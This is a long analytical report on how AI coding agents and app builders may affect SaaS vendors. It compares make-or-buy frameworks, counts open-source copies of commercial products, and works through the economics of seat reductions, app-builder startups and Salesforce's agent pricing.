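Vendors often cite their data as protection, but it protects them less when it belongs to the customer. A credit agency sells facts about other companies, whereas a sales program mostly holds the customer's own records. The customer can usually export those records, so they protect the vendor only to the extent that moving them is expensive.

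An essay in the business school publication INSEAD Knowledge argues that companies buy business software largely to transfer risk to the vendor. They pay for security certificates, compliance with privacy law, and someone to sue after a data leak. In 12 Grams of Carbon's newsletter *Tech Things*, a software engineer who has led strong engineering teams at two startups says that not knowing how to build a product has never been his reason for buying SaaS. He pays for a project tracker because maintaining one would waste his team's time. If he is typical, customers' ability to build software is a poor guide to whether they will.

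Exposure also depends on the customer. The investment firm Recognize considers products sold to small businesses more vulnerable because these customers watch costs closely, switch easily and can tolerate more risk. It adds that AI makes switching cheaper by cleaning up data and documenting how people work. But small businesses are the least likely to employ anyone who can maintain a home-made program, so they may be more likely to switch to a cheaper vendor than to build a replacement.

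A product can be easy to replace in one layer and hard to replace in another. In *SaaS Isn't Dead. Sameness Is*, Fowler (2026) expects companies to keep paying others to host and secure important software, maintain authoritative data, follow changes in regulation and connect to outside networks. But he doubts that ten thousand companies will keep using substantially the same application, and forecasts that a vendor may instead run one service underneath ten thousand different ones. The vendor would then keep its customers but might have trouble charging them for screens they had designed themselves.

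### Klotz's seven factors and four types of application

Klotz reaches his conclusions by asking how AI changes each of seven factors that researchers have long used to explain why companies make or buy software.

- **Lifetime cost** now favours building much more for simple applications, but hardly at all for the most critical ones.
- **Strategic differentiation**, or whether the software gives the company an edge over competitors, favours building in more cases, because custom work that was once too expensive has become affordable.
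- **Specificity** favours building at a lower threshold than before.
- **Lock-in** moderately favours building.
- **Speed** favours building for new kinds of application and buying where mature products exist.
- **Quality and compliance** still strongly favour buying in regulated fields.
- **Organisational capability** works as a threshold that a company has to reach before the other six factors matter.

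He then sorts applications by their complexity, how specific they are to one company and how much regulation they face.

| Type | Examples | Complexity, specificity, compliance | Klotz's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commodity utilities | Internal tools, simple dashboards, basic workflow automation | Low, low, low | Build by default, unless the product's integrations are valuable or the company lacks the skills |
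| Differentiating custom applications | Features for the company's own clients, automation of its own processes | Low to medium, high, low to medium | Consider building first |
| Regulated standard applications | Personnel systems in regulated industries, financial reporting, health records | Medium, low, high | Buy from a certified vendor and review the choice periodically |
| Mission-critical systems of record | Core banking, supply-chain platforms, the core of a company's accounting and stock system | High, medium to high, high | Keep buying, and build only extensions or outlying modules |

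Two of the four types favour building, but one of them, differentiating custom applications, is no great threat to SaaS vendors. According to Klotz, standard packages can't provide these applications, so companies have mostly written them at some expense or gone without. He adds that they stop giving any company an edge if every company can build them cheaply.

That leaves commodity utilities, where customers could most directly replace something they now rent. Klotz's reasoning here is weaker than his verdict suggests. He writes that low specificity removes one of the main arguments for buying, but in Williamson's theory, which he uses, it is a reason to buy. In his own analysis of speed, the shift towards building is smallest in categories full of mature products. The case for building a utility therefore depends almost entirely on cost, and replacing a cheap tool saves little unless many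 people in one organisation pay for it.

Klotz expects companies to replace individual modules while keeping the platform. Until now they have had to choose between one vendor's suite, whose parts work together but fit the company's needs less well, and specialist products that fit better but are expensive to connect. With coding agents, a company could rent the core, including its data model and compliance functions, and build the parts that distinguish it from competitors. The platform vendor would lose some add-on sales, while a specialist vendor whose whole product is one such part could lose the customer.

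Klotz's verdicts depend on where he draws the boundaries, as a company's own supply-chain software can be both critical and a source of advantage.

### How Bain and Selland sort the same products

In a report for Bain, Crawford and colleagues sort individual workflows instead of whole applications. They ask how much of the user's work AI can automate, which depends partly on how repetitive the task is, how many exceptions it has and how bad an error would be. They also ask how easily outside AI could take over the workflow. Taking it over is harder if outsiders can't observe it, if it depends on proprietary data or certification, or if switching is expensive.

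| | Hard for outside AI to take over | Easy for outside AI to take over |
|---|---|---|
| **AI can automate little of the user's work** | Procore's cost accounting for building projects; Medidata's random assignment of patients in clinical trials | HubSpot's contact lists; Monday.com's task boards |
| **AI can automate much of the user's work** | Guidewire's decisions on insurance claims | Intercom's first-line customer support; Tipalti's invoice processing; ADP's approval of time entries |

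In the bottom right of this grid, the "battlegrounds", existing vendors have the advantage but must replace their own products with AI to keep it. In the top right, the "spending compresses" scenario, other companies' agents take some of the value. Vendors are safest on the left, and those in the bottom left can also grow by selling full automation.

Bain's grid puts ADP, a payroll company, among the most exposed, while Klotz would leave personnel and payroll systems with certified vendors. These views are compatible because payroll involves different kinds of work. Approving an employee's hours is a small step that a manager can check, but calculating the tax on those hours is not, so a vendor could lose the first task and keep the second. Sorting by workflow shows this difference, though it can exaggerate the danger to vendors, because customers pay for whole products and may not get a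 refund for a step they no longer use.

Selland (2026), in *The SaaSpocalypse May Be Overstated, But It’s Not Wrong*, divides the market into personal and enterprise SaaS. With personal SaaS, such as word processors, spreadsheets and presentation programs, each person works alone in their own copy, even if their company buys thousands of seats. Enterprise SaaS manages processes that run across several people, systems and organisations. Selland argues that personal software will lose users first, because leaving it is one person's decision and costs little. He considers Salesforce and Workday safer for now, but expects such vendors to lose workflows one at a time.

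Selland and Klotz differ on which products generative AI would replace first. Klotz starts with small internal tools and dashboards, while Selland starts with programs like Excel and Photoshop. Such programs don't fit any of Klotz's four types, since they are complex but generic and lightly regulated, though he acknowledges that his three dimensions allow more combinations than the four he describes.

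Selland and Klotz disagree partly about what will replace established products. Selland's main example is his own use of Anthropic's tools for slides, documents, spreadsheets and design, and he describes himself as an enthusiastic customer. Somebody who switches from Microsoft's presentation program to Anthropic's is still renting software, but from a different supplier. Selland may therefore be right about which vendors will face new competition first. Klotz's order is the better guide to what customers will build, because a dashboard for one office is much easier to build than a spreadsheet program.

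An employee can stop using a program whenever she likes, but her employer usually signs the contract. The vendor loses money only when the employer notices the unused seat and stops paying for it.

There is more agreement about systems of record. Klotz, Selland and Bain's consultants all regard them as well protected for now, but differ over how long this will last. *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't*, a Fortune commentary by Henriques and two co-authors (2026), goes further. It argues that AI models are becoming interchangeable while the data they work on is becoming more valuable, so the vendors that hold that data will gain.

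### A search for copies of twelve products

Malo and colleagues looked for evidence of which products people were already copying. They chose 12 commercial products in advance to avoid picking only those with famous copies.

| Category | Products |
|---|---|
| Screen recording | Screen Studio, Loom |
| Writing | Grammarly, QuillBot |
| PDF tools | Adobe Acrobat, Smallpdf |
| Images and design | Adobe Photoshop, Canva |
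| Productivity | Notion, Trello |
| Tools for developers | Postman, Retool |

They then searched code-sharing sites, web lists and forum posts for alternatives and found 1,211 candidates. Of these, 575 were open-source projects that passed an automatic screen. The screen required a match to the product's core function and at least 20 stars on GitHub, and it excluded archived projects and forks (copies of other projects). The matching relied partly on keywords, so some of the 575 may do something else, and the true number could be much lower. Only 45 projects met a stricter rule requiring at least 50 stars and a description that named the commercial product.

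About a third of the 575 alternatives (191) appeared after February 2025, when coding agents arrived. Some of that growth reflects an increase in new projects of every kind. But projects calling themselves an "open source alternative" also became more common relative to all new projects on GitHub, rising from 3.3 per 100,000 in 2022 to 11.9 in the year to autumn 2026. Of the alternatives begun after February 2025, 47% contain instructions for coding agents, compared with 11% of the older ones.

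The differences between products fit the idea that those doing narrow tasks are replaced first. All six alternatives to Screen Studio, which does little besides record a screen, date from after February 2025, as do four of the five for Smallpdf. But these numbers are very small, and a product that has been on sale for longer has had more time to attract older copies. QuillBot had no new alternatives, though its task is about as narrow as any. If its users have turned to chat assistants instead, counting copies would miss the products that customers can most easily do without.

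Two thirds of the 575 alternatives existed before coding agents, and the commercial products survived them. Free code has never been enough to make most customers leave. Agents could change this by making it easier to adapt and repair someone else's project, but the newer projects may not last. In the smaller group of 45, projects begun before ChatGPT have a median of 167 contributors and newer ones have a median of four, though the older projects have had more time to recruit.

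None of the 12 products is a payroll system, a ledger or a core banking platform. The search can therefore compare narrow tools with somewhat broader ones, but it can't test whether regulation or shared company records protect a vendor.

### Customers who build and customers who need fewer seats

A vendor whose product nobody could rebuild may still lose revenue if AI agents let its customers buy fewer seats. Bain's *Why SaaS Stocks Have Dropped* (2026) gives the example of a customer that buys 450 seats instead of 500 and has an AI agent do the remaining work. The vendor keeps the customer but earns 10% less from it than it would have. Bain raises this risk in the same passage, though it thinks the protections of most systems of record remain strong.

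The research company Gartner (2026) estimated that up to $234 billion of spending on business applications is at risk by 2030, about 20% of what companies will then spend on SaaS applications. Gartner attributes the risk to agents that complete tasks across several systems, so that employees seldom need to open the applications. People sometimes cite the estimate as if it described customers building their own software, but vendors could lose this spending even if customers build nothing, and the underlying applications may be as necessary as ever.

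The two dangers can also affect different products. A screen recorder is easy to rebuild, but an AI agent doesn't reduce the number of employees who want to show a colleague something on their screen. Help-desk software is hard to rebuild for a large company, but an agent that answers half the questions could halve the number of people who need a seat.

The table rates eight well-known vendors using the features above. The ratings are judgements, since nobody has measured either kind of exposure company by company.

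| Vendor | Main products | Exposure to customers who build | Exposure to fewer seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | Customer records for sales and support | Low for the records, moderate for reports and add-ons | High |
| HubSpot | Marketing and sales software | Moderate | Moderate |
| ServiceNow | Internal requests and IT support | Low | High |
| Workday | Personnel and finance | Low | Moderate |
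| Adobe | Image, video and document software | High for simple jobs, low for professional work | Moderate |
| Atlassian | Project tracking for software teams | Moderate for Jira, high for Trello and Loom | High |
| ADP | Payroll | Low for pay, moderate for approvals | Moderate |
| Intuit | Accounting for small businesses | Low for the accounts, moderate for reports | Low |

**Salesforce** mentions both dangers in its annual report. It lists among its competitors would-be customers who may develop applications for internal use. The term "would-be" suggests lost new sales more than cancellations. In a separate passage on renewals, Salesforce says it might lose business because, among other reasons, its customers have fewer users. It gives no figures for either risk.

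A basic sales program is easy to write. *Tech Things*, much like Nadella, calls it little more than a CRUD application. The hard part of leaving Salesforce is moving years of customer history and reconnecting every department that uses it. Salesforce observes that companies heavily invested in another vendor's software may be unwilling to switch to its own, and the same reluctance helps it keep its existing customers.

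Henriques and his co-authors argue that an agent closing a sale still needs somewhere to look up the customer, record each contact and store the contract. This is a good reason to think companies will keep the database, but they may pay for fewer seats, because one agent can look up and record information for several salespeople who no longer log in. To earn as much as before, Salesforce would then need to charge for the agent's work.

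**HubSpot** is more exposed to customers building their own software, especially in its peripheral features. Its annual report names vibe-coded software as a possible alternative, and its contact lists fall in the exposed part of Bain's grid. A marketing employee can check a list of contacts by reading it, and a mistake usually means a poorly targeted email. December 2025 research from the marketing-technology newsletter chiefmartec found that 30.1% of marketing teams were replacing some existing SaaS functions with AI, while 85.4% were using AI to enhance existing functions. Some of the 30.1% may have bought an AI product instead of building anything, so the figure is better evidence that functions can be replaced than that customers are building the replacements.

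**ServiceNow** is harder to replace because companies use it across several departments. A request for a new laptop may need approval from a manager, an order from purchasing and an entry in the accounts. ServiceNow (2026) states in its annual report that more than 90% of its customers use several such workflows. A customer could rebuild one of them and still need the product for the others.

ServiceNow's chief executive, Bill McDermott, told Fortune (2026) that the company was absorbing companies that sell a single feature, "by the hundreds of applications". He had reason to stress this, because he was arguing that investors should value ServiceNow more highly than other SaaS vendors. If he is right, makers of point tools (subscription products that do one narrow job) will face pressure from large platforms as well as from customers who build their own software. ServiceNow's own weak point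 is the seats it sells for support workers. Bain lists support tickets among the activities that AI can automate most readily, because they are numerous, digital and low-stakes.

**Workday** combines almost everything that makes software hard to replace. Many departments share its records, auditors and regulators examine them, and mistakes affect people's pay. Workday (2026) named Anthropic among the customers that had expanded their business with it. Anthropic makes one of the leading coding agents, so its choice suggests that access to such agents isn't enough to make a company build its own personnel system. But Anthropic is only one customer, and it may have needed a bigger contract because it was growing fast and had hired more people.

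Workday's data is a less convincing defence against customers building their own software. In the letter from its previous annual report, Workday (2025) called its collection of personnel and financial data the world's largest and cleanest, with more than a trillion transactions in a year. Data on that scale may help Workday train better AI features, but a company that wants to track its own employees' holidays doesn't need other companies' transactions.

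Vendors of HR software commonly charge by the size of the customer's whole workforce, so their exposure differs from ServiceNow's. An agent that does half the HR department's work barely changes the bill, but layoffs anywhere in the company reduce it.

**Adobe** is the clearest case of a vendor whose exposure depends on the customer. Its Acrobat and Photoshop are two of the 12 products in the search by Malo and colleagues. An office worker who merges PDF files or crops pictures works alone, can see whether the result is right and loses little if it isn't. A professional retoucher needs hundreds of functions and files that clients can open. Adobe could also lose seats if companies use AI to produce more images with fewer designers. Selland also names Adobe among the vendors that Anthropic is now attacking, which is competition from another seller.

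**Atlassian** sells Jira, a program for tracking work on software projects, to the customers best able to build a replacement. It also owns Trello and Loom, two more products in the search. A small team could replace a Trello board without much trouble. Jira is harder to leave once several teams have tied their code and schedules to it, and the engineer who writes *Tech Things* names it as something he would rather buy than build. The larger danger is probably that customers will need fewer Jira accounts, since they may employ fewer developers if agents write most of the code.

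**ADP** and **Intuit** are protected more by the need to follow tax law and calculate correctly than by the difficulty of their code. Tax rates and filing rules change, somebody has to keep up with them everywhere a customer has employees, and an error may bring a penalty. Fowler expects companies to keep buying these services. Dashboards are less safe. Recognize points out that agents can easily copy software that only makes charts and tables from another program's data.

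In early 2026 Anthropic connected its Claude Cowork assistant to several SaaS products, including Intuit's. The Daily Upside, a financial newsletter, took this as a possible sign that AI will work alongside such software. A shop owner could then ask the assistant which invoices are overdue and rarely open the accounting program, but would still need the program to store the invoices. The furniture maker could build its own page for approving employees' hours, send the totals to ADP and keep paying ADP to run payroll.

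## Exposed startups, and the companies that sell app-building tools

If the furniture maker builds its own page for approving hours, ADP can still sell it payroll services, but a company that sold only such a page would lose the customer. Many small software companies are in this position because they sell tools that each do one job, often to customers who can leave at the end of any month.

### Pressure from customers and from new sellers

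Cheaper development brings in rivals as well as letting customers build, and the rivals may push the price well below what building would cost.

Suppose 200 offices want a program for booking meeting rooms. An office could build one in 10 hours and maintain it in an hour a month, so at $100 an hour its first year would cost $2,200. A founder who needs $100,000 a year to run the product and pay herself could charge $500 if all 200 offices subscribed. No seller can charge more than $2,200, because an office would then build its own, so each seller needs at least 46 customers and the market has room for four sellers at most. If coding agents let the founder run the product in a fifth of her time, she needs only $20,000 from it. Each seller can then survive on 10 customers, and the market has room for 20 sellers. Competition among them would probably lower the price a lot, even if no office built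 its own program.

Small products used to have some protection because their markets weren't worth entering. A rival that spent $100,000 copying a $120-a-year tool had to sell more than 830 yearly subscriptions to recover the money, but if the copy costs $2,000, it only has to sell 17.

Finding those customers is still hard. *바이브 코딩 1인 창업, 돈 번 사람은 정말 있나* (Lee, 2026) cites an analysis of 986 one-person startups with revenue confirmed by their payment accounts. In a core group of 528 with revenue, the median was $445 a month. Malo and colleagues cite research by Demirer and co-authors, who found more new applications in software marketplaces but no matching rise in total use. The average new seller may therefore be a weak competitor, though most of them can fail and still leave a customer with the one cheap alternative it needs.

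Early success may not last either. *You (Still) Can't Vibe-Code a Product* (Brodzinski, 2026) revisits three startups that had built their products with Lovable and reported fast growth. One, Quicktables, had reported €90,000 in annual recurring revenue after two months, but its owner has since sold it with little publicity. The revenue figures for all three startups are self-reported.

### Which small companies have closed

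In November 2026 the software engineer Cassidy Williams listed five products, all for developers and small companies, whose owners had recently announced closures: Mem, Lemon Squeezy, Val Town, Deno and Pulley. In *Why are all the indie-friendly products dying at the same time?* (2026), she suggests three causes. Many such companies raised money when it was easy to get, up to about 2021, and couldn't raise more in 2026. Large platforms bought others, as Stripe did with Lemon Squeezy and Cloudflare with Deno. And an AI agent can now reproduce in minutes features that used to justify a subscription of $15 a month.

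The third cause fits Williams's examples least well. Lemon Squeezy handled payments, while Val Town and Deno's hosting service provided servers to run customers' code. A customer can't replace these services just by having an agent write a program. Williams was giving her impressions as one developer, and none of these closures is good evidence that customers had built replacements.

Some small sellers are doing well. *ZIRP-era startups are shutting in droves* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes the blogger Manuel Moreale, who thinks the survivors are services that charged a reasonable price from the start. Manton Reece, who founded the blogging service Micro.blog and has run it for ten years, writes in *Bootstrapped* (2026) that Micro.blog is doing well. He is the only source for this, and he remarks that nobody on the internet really knows whether a small software business is profitable or just somebody's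 side project.

### Products built on someone else's model

Some startups sell a thin layer over another company's AI model. They add instructions, screens and perhaps a few connections, then send the user's request to the model and pay for each use. Suppose such a startup charges $15 a month for drafting replies to suppliers and pays $3 of it to the model company. A customer who already has a general assistant may get similar drafts from it at no extra cost. The startup can't charge less than $3 for long, and the model company may also be selling that assistant.

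A startup's layer on top of a model can be worth paying for if it includes data, service or a sales network that the model company lacks. The Information reports that revenue is rising at Rogo and Hebbia, which sell AI tools to financial firms, even as a finance product based on Anthropic's Claude threatens them. So a model company's entry into a market doesn't immediately drive out the startups already there.

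Internal-tool platforms such as Retool let a company's staff assemble screens for jobs such as issuing refunds, using ready-made parts connected to the company's databases. This saves programmers from writing each screen from scratch, which used to take too long. A coding agent removes much of that advantage, but companies still need approved connections, permissions and a record of who changed what. A platform like Retool is therefore safer if customers pay for control over access to their data than if they pay mainly to save programming time. Customers could also keep the subscription and have an agent assemble the screens inside the platform, which would make its screen-building tools less important.

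### Wilkinson's argument and a reply

On 30 November 2026, Andrew Wilkinson argued on X that the traditional software business model may be ending. Wilkinson is co-founder and executive chairman of Tiny, which has long bought and invested in software companies. He knows what such businesses earn, and he loses as an owner if he is right, though he could also gain by buying companies from worried founders for less.

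Wilkinson expects the world to have more software than ever, according to *科技投資人示警：AI吞噬，SaaS黃金時代將終結* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times. He thinks OpenAI, Anthropic and Google will gradually destroy the high margins and competitive advantages that made software founders rich. He compares software to aluminium, which was once a precious metal. Cheap refining made the industry much bigger, but the craftsmen who made luxury aluminium goods lost their trade. He expects software to become more like online retail, with thin margins and fierce competition, except for technology giants with cheap computing and companies with physical assets, their own networks or direct access to customers.

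One reason he gives is that a single manager with five AI agents might do the work of a 30-person sales or support team, so a company could drop 29 seats and still use Salesforce. Another is that agents can work directly on databases and move data between systems, so familiar screens and difficult migrations do less to keep customers with a vendor.

Wilkinson calculates that if progress continues at the same rate, AI will generate something like Excel in eight seconds by 2031. He starts from a spreadsheet program that Matthew Berman, who makes technology videos, built with Claude Fable 5.2. It took about 50 hours and would have cost about $11,700 at list prices, and Berman didn't check it against every function in Excel. Going from 50 hours to eight seconds would be a 22,500-fold speedup, or about sevenfold every year for five years. The length of the tasks that agents can complete has grown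 about that fast since 2023, but an agent that can handle longer tasks doesn't necessarily do the same task in less time.

Most of Wilkinson's examples of damage so far don't involve customers building software. He cites Stack Overflow, a free website where programmers answer each other's questions. Malo and colleagues found that new questions there have fallen 99.1% from their 2022 level, but the decline began years before ChatGPT. He also cites Notion, which closed the interface of its email program in September. Notion had said that more than half of the program's users were already handling their mail through AI agents, so it shifted its effort to an agent service. Those users had an assistant do the task but didn't build a replacement for the program.

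The programmer Brandur Leach had answered much of this six months earlier in *The Minimum Viable Unit of Saleable Software* (2026). He points out that AI has made software cheap to build but not free, since somebody still has to refine it dozens of times and maintain it. He therefore expects a range of prices at which small software companies can survive. In the meeting-room example, the range is $500 to $2,200 a year. Leach had reason to hope he was right, since he was starting such a company himself.

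Leach's argument works well against the idea that every customer will build, but less well against Wilkinson's claim about margins, because rival sellers can push prices to the bottom of the range. Startup to Last, a podcast by two software founders, observes in *Tool proliferation* that businesses are buying more and more tools in the age of AI. This is also weak evidence against Wilkinson's claim, because customers could buy more tools while each seller earns less. Arbesman (2026), in *Software Finds Its Natural Size*, is relaxed about this prospect because he thinks software companies no longer all need venture capital or enormous growth, so a product can stay as small as its market. Staying small may suit a founder who wants a modest income, but not an investor who paid for rapid growth.

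### Why app builders may have the same weakness

Lovable, which sells an app-building tool, has reported very fast growth, though all the figures come from the company itself. Stan (2026), in *Lovable*, gives annual recurring revenue of $500 million in June 2026, with 146 employees. Co-founder Fabian Hedin put revenue at $600 million in September and said that two thirds of the Fortune 500 use Lovable, often after employees found it for themselves (Constantin's *'Now you can have an agent navigate it'*, 2026). In November its head of growth, Elena Verna, wrote in *How did Lovable grow so fast?* (2026) that recurring revenue was "over $600 million". Growth may have slowed that autumn, or Lovable may have rounded the November figure down.

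Reuters' *Vibe-coding startup Lovable raises $400 million at $13.3 billion valuation* (2026) reports that the company's value had doubled since December. The August valuation is about 22 times the revenue Hedin reported a month later, which makes sense only if investors expect the company to grow and keep its customers.

Recurring revenue is a poor guide to loyalty when customers pay by the month. An app-building company with a million customers paying $25 a month has a run rate (one month's revenue multiplied by 12) of $300 million. If a quarter of its customers cancel every month and nobody new joins, it will collect only about $97 million over the next 12 months. Someone who wanted a single tool may finish it in the first week and cancel. Lovable and Replit are private companies, so they don't have to publish their cancellation rates or gross margins.

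Lovable's own figures suggest that many projects get little use. JDN's *L'objectif de Lovable est de devenir le cofondateur de votre start-up* (2026) reports that users had created 50 million projects by July, and Verna writes that they add 1.2 million a week. She also reports more than a billion monthly visits to applications built with Lovable. That is probably fewer than 20 visits a month per project on average, and a few popular applications presumably get most of the visits.

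A customer who stays may also be expensive to serve. The table shows the total gross profit from a customer who pays $25 a month, before hosting and marketing costs.

| Customers who cancel each month | Model use costs $5 a month | Model use costs $20 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $400 | $100 |
| 25% | $80 | $20 |

Heavy users probably stay longer but cost more to serve, so they may bring in about $100. Light users cost little to serve, but they bring in about $80 if they leave quickly. The best customers have a finished application that other people rely on, so they keep paying for hosting and rarely use the model.

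Replit limits the cost of heavy users by selling credits for model use. In August, ChangeRadar's *Replit* listed the Pro plan at $95 a month, billed annually, with $100 of monthly credits. Replit can make money on that plan if it pays less for models than it charges in credits, or if customers leave credits unspent. Customers dislike watching their credits run out, and that month Replit introduced a Free Mode for subscribers that handles simple tasks with OpenAI's small Luna model. In Forlini's *Replit taps OpenAI's low-cost Luna model for new 'Free Mode'* (2026), Replit's president, Michele Catasta, says an 80% cut in Luna's price made Free Mode possible. If OpenAI raised the price again, Replit would have to absorb the cost, find another model or withdraw the offer.

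The choice of model matters a great deal at these prices. Building one Vibe Code Bench application costs about $22 with Claude Fable 5.2, more than the $20 a month Replit charges for its Core plan. With GPT-6.2 Sol, $20 would cover six. App builders may pay less than list price, but their users request many more changes than a benchmark includes.

The model companies both supply app builders and compete with them. Lovable announced in September that customers could build with Claude Opus 5.5, so Anthropic presumably earns money when Lovable's customers build more. Anthropic also sells Claude Code, which is included in a $20-a-month Claude subscription. OpenAI is in a similar position with Codex. Both can offer their own models at cost, while an app builder has to pay their prices and add a margin.

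DevTools Review's *AI App Builder vs AI Coding Tool (2026)* describes a common way app builders lose customers. A user makes a first version in a builder, then copies the code to GitHub and continues in Claude Code or Cursor when the project needs more serious work. Lovable and Vercel's v0 let users copy their code to GitHub on free plans, while Emergent requires a $20 plan and Base44 a $40 plan. Restricting this feature may keep some customers longer, but it gives careful ones a reason to choose another builder.

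App builders therefore have good reason to earn money from services they provide after the code is written. Bolt, Lovable and Replit can keep charging for hosting. Vercel was already a hosting company when it introduced v0, so it can afford to earn little from building applications if they stay on its servers. Wix, which hosts websites, bought Base44 for $80 million in cash when the builder was six months old, according to Lee. The investor Mark Cuban made a broader version of this argument in July, as Constantin reports in *Mark Cuban* (2026). He thinks Lovable and Replit can survive competition from Anthropic and OpenAI if they own the customer's workflow and not just the code. Hedin plans for Lovable to become an agent that keeps helping after it has built the application, though OpenAI and Anthropic could sell that kind of help too.

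### App builders that are closing

Hosting customers' applications hasn't kept every app builder in business. PYMNTS's *The Vibe-Coding Boom Has Its First Casualties* (December 2026) reports that Mocha, Anything and Rocket are shutting down and that customers have to move their applications.

Rocket, an Indian company, had raised $25.2 million and had more than 1.5 million users, according to Webrazzi's *Lovable ve Replit'in rakibi yapay zeka girişimi Rocket kapanıyor* (2026). *Lovable-konkurrent lägger ned* (Colliander, 2026) reports that a planned funding round had collapsed and that people had questioned Rocket's revenue figures. Rocket's investors included Salesforce's venture arm, so a SaaS vendor had invested in a company that sold a substitute for SaaS.

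The startup Anything offered databases, payments and hosting along with its app builder. *Vibe-Coding Startup Anything Shuts Down Its AI App Builder* (Faisal, 2026) reports that investors had valued the company at $100 million a year before the closure. By the time it announced the closure, it had spent $19.5 million of investors' money, according to Developpez.com's *Anything, une start-up de vibe-coding dont la valorisation atteignait autrefois 100 M$*. Apple had removed its app from the App Store earlier in the year. Both companies needed outside money to continue even though demand for AI-built software was growing, but neither closure proves that customers built once and left.

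Their customers still depend on a vendor that can shut down, a problem they might have hoped to avoid by leaving SaaS. The app builder Anything plans to stop hosting on 4 January 2027 and to delete code and databases after 4 March. Rocket closes on 31 December. GeekRadar's *Rocket.new is shutting down. Saving the code is only half the move* (2026) warns that downloading a project won't keep a website running, because the owner must also find a new host. A purchasing manager who can't read code may need another AI subscription to make the move.

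### Where the subscription money goes

When a company builds a replacement for subscription software, only part of the old fee goes to AI companies. In the purchase-approval example, the vendor loses $120,000 in fees over three years, but most of the replacement's cost is staff time and possible losses from failures. Hosting and model charges might each come to a few thousand dollars at most. AI companies would receive much more if agents took over the maintenance, though presumably less than the company would have paid staff to do it.

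Replit (2026) reports that it wanted to reduce costs by bringing the monitoring of its applications in-house, and that its agents built a monitoring platform in two days within a $3,000 budget. The company published this account to promote the product that built the platform. The budget covers building and testing, but Replit will also have to run the platform on its own infrastructure.

Companies that sell AI are taking in large sums. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has passed a revenue run rate of $1.4 billion, and its valuation has tripled since May to $78 billion, according to *Cognition raises over $3B at a $78B valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026). *OpenAI's Run Rate Is Flat at $50 Billion* (Pritchard, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report on OpenAI's revenue at the end of November and notes that Anthropic calculates its own figure differently. OpenAI's total includes ordinary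 chat subscriptions, and much of the spending on coding agents comes from professional programmers. These figures don't show how much money customers have moved from SaaS.

An individual who replaces subscription software may just end up paying a different company. Someone who cancels two $10-a-month tools and uses Replit's $20 Core plan to replace them saves nothing, and Replit passes part of her money to a model company. She starts saving when she replaces a third tool. If she then moves all three to her own computer, she can cancel Replit too, though she may need it again if one of them breaks.

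## How software vendors are responding

SaaS vendors want customers' AI spending to go to them, or at least not to replace what customers already pay them. They are changing what they charge for, offering their own tools for generating applications, controlling access to the data they store and forming partnerships with AI companies. Salesforce has done all four and publishes many of its prices, so it is the easiest to study.

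### From seats to tasks, and partly back

Vendors that lose seats to AI agents could make up the lost revenue by charging for the agents' work. When Salesforce launched its agent platform, Agentforce, in autumn 2024, it charged $2 per conversation. Futurum's *Salesforce Announces Flex Credit Pricing* reports that some organisations balked at this price. Salesforce conceded that one flat price didn't suit customers with many different uses, since some tasks are worth more than others.

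In May 2025 Salesforce (2025) introduced Flex Credits, which cost $500 per 100,000. An action, such as updating a customer's record, costs 20 credits, or 10 cents. Soon afterwards Salesforce introduced an add-on that gives one employee unlimited use of agents for $125 a month. Adam Mansfield, who advises companies on software contracts, saw the add-on as a response to customers' worries about paying by use. By November 2026 Salesforce's price list no longer showed a price per conversation, according to the independent guide *Salesforce Agentforce Credits & Cost Model*.

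In September 2026 Salesforce moved further back towards seat-based pricing by announcing three editions of its sales and service software that include AI features and a yearly allowance of credits. Subscription Insider (2026) notes that other software companies are also putting a fixed amount of AI use into their subscriptions. These subscriptions match Nadella's description of a seat as a bundle of usage rights.

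| What the customer pays for | List price | Effect of heavier use |
|---|---|---|
| Seat in the Core, Advanced or Max edition | $195, $395 or $550 a month | None until the company has used its credits |
| Add-on with unlimited use by one employee | $125 a month | Salesforce bears the cost |
| One action by an agent | $0.10 | The bill rises with each action |
| One customer problem that an agent resolves | $2 | The bill rises with each success |

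### A support team with 100 seats

Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* gives the example of 100 support workers who each use an agent to help with three cases a day, 20 days a month. At three actions per case, the 6,000 cases cost $1,800 a month. The unlimited add-on for all 100 workers would cost $12,500. It includes other AI features, but for this job alone it would pay off only if each worker handled about 21 cases a day.

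The company had been paying $19,500 a month for 100 Core seats. Now suppose the agent improves enough to resolve half the cases by itself, and the company gives up 50 seats. The table shows what Salesforce would then receive, depending on how it charges for the agent's 3,000 cases.

| Pricing | Seats | Agent | Total | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No charge for the agent | $9,750 | $0 | $9,750 | −50% |
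| $0.10 per action | $9,750 | $900 | $10,650 | −45% |
| $2 per resolved case | $9,750 | $6,000 | $15,750 | −19% |
| $2 per resolved case, and the other 50 seats move to Advanced | $19,750 | $6,000 | $25,750 | +32% |

These totals leave out the credits that come with each edition. They are worth only $2,500 a year with Core and $5,000 with Advanced, however many seats the company has.

Charging by the action hardly helps Salesforce here, because a seat brings in $195 a month and the 60 cases its user handled would bring in only $18. Charging $2 per resolved case would bring in $120. At that price, Salesforce would match its seat revenue if each worker handled about 98 cases a month, so per-case pricing protects it best where staff deal with many short cases.

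The last row shows why Salesforce would want to sell more expensive seats. An Advanced seat costs slightly more than two Core seats, so Salesforce loses no seat revenue if a customer cuts half its users and upgrades the rest. A customer that no longer pays 50 salaries may accept the higher bill, but it could instead keep the cheaper seats and buy its agent from another company.

Each way of charging for agents also has weaknesses. When vendors charge per action, customers can't easily predict the bill. *Salesforce Agentforce Credits & Cost Model* reports that unused credits expire at the end of a contract term, and that a customer request for a hard cap on credit spending was still open in October 2026.

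When a vendor charges for results, it and the buyer have to agree on what counts as success. According to the same guide, Salesforce counts a case as resolved if the exchange has at least two turns, the customer doesn't end with negative feedback and the agent doesn't pass the case to a person. A customer who gives up without complaining could therefore count as a success, and the company using the agent would pay $2.

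### How model costs lower the margin

Salesforce pays for a model each time an agent acts but charges a flat 10 cents per action, so its margin depends on which model it uses and how much text the model processes. The table uses list prices and an assumed 500 tokens of output per action, though Salesforce presumably gets a discount.

| Model and text it reads | Model cost per action | Left from 10 cents |
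|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol, 5,000 tokens | 1.5 cents | 8.5 cents |
| Claude Fable 5.2, 5,000 tokens | 6 cents | 4 cents |
| Claude Fable 5.2, 20,000 tokens | 18 cents | A loss of 8 cents |

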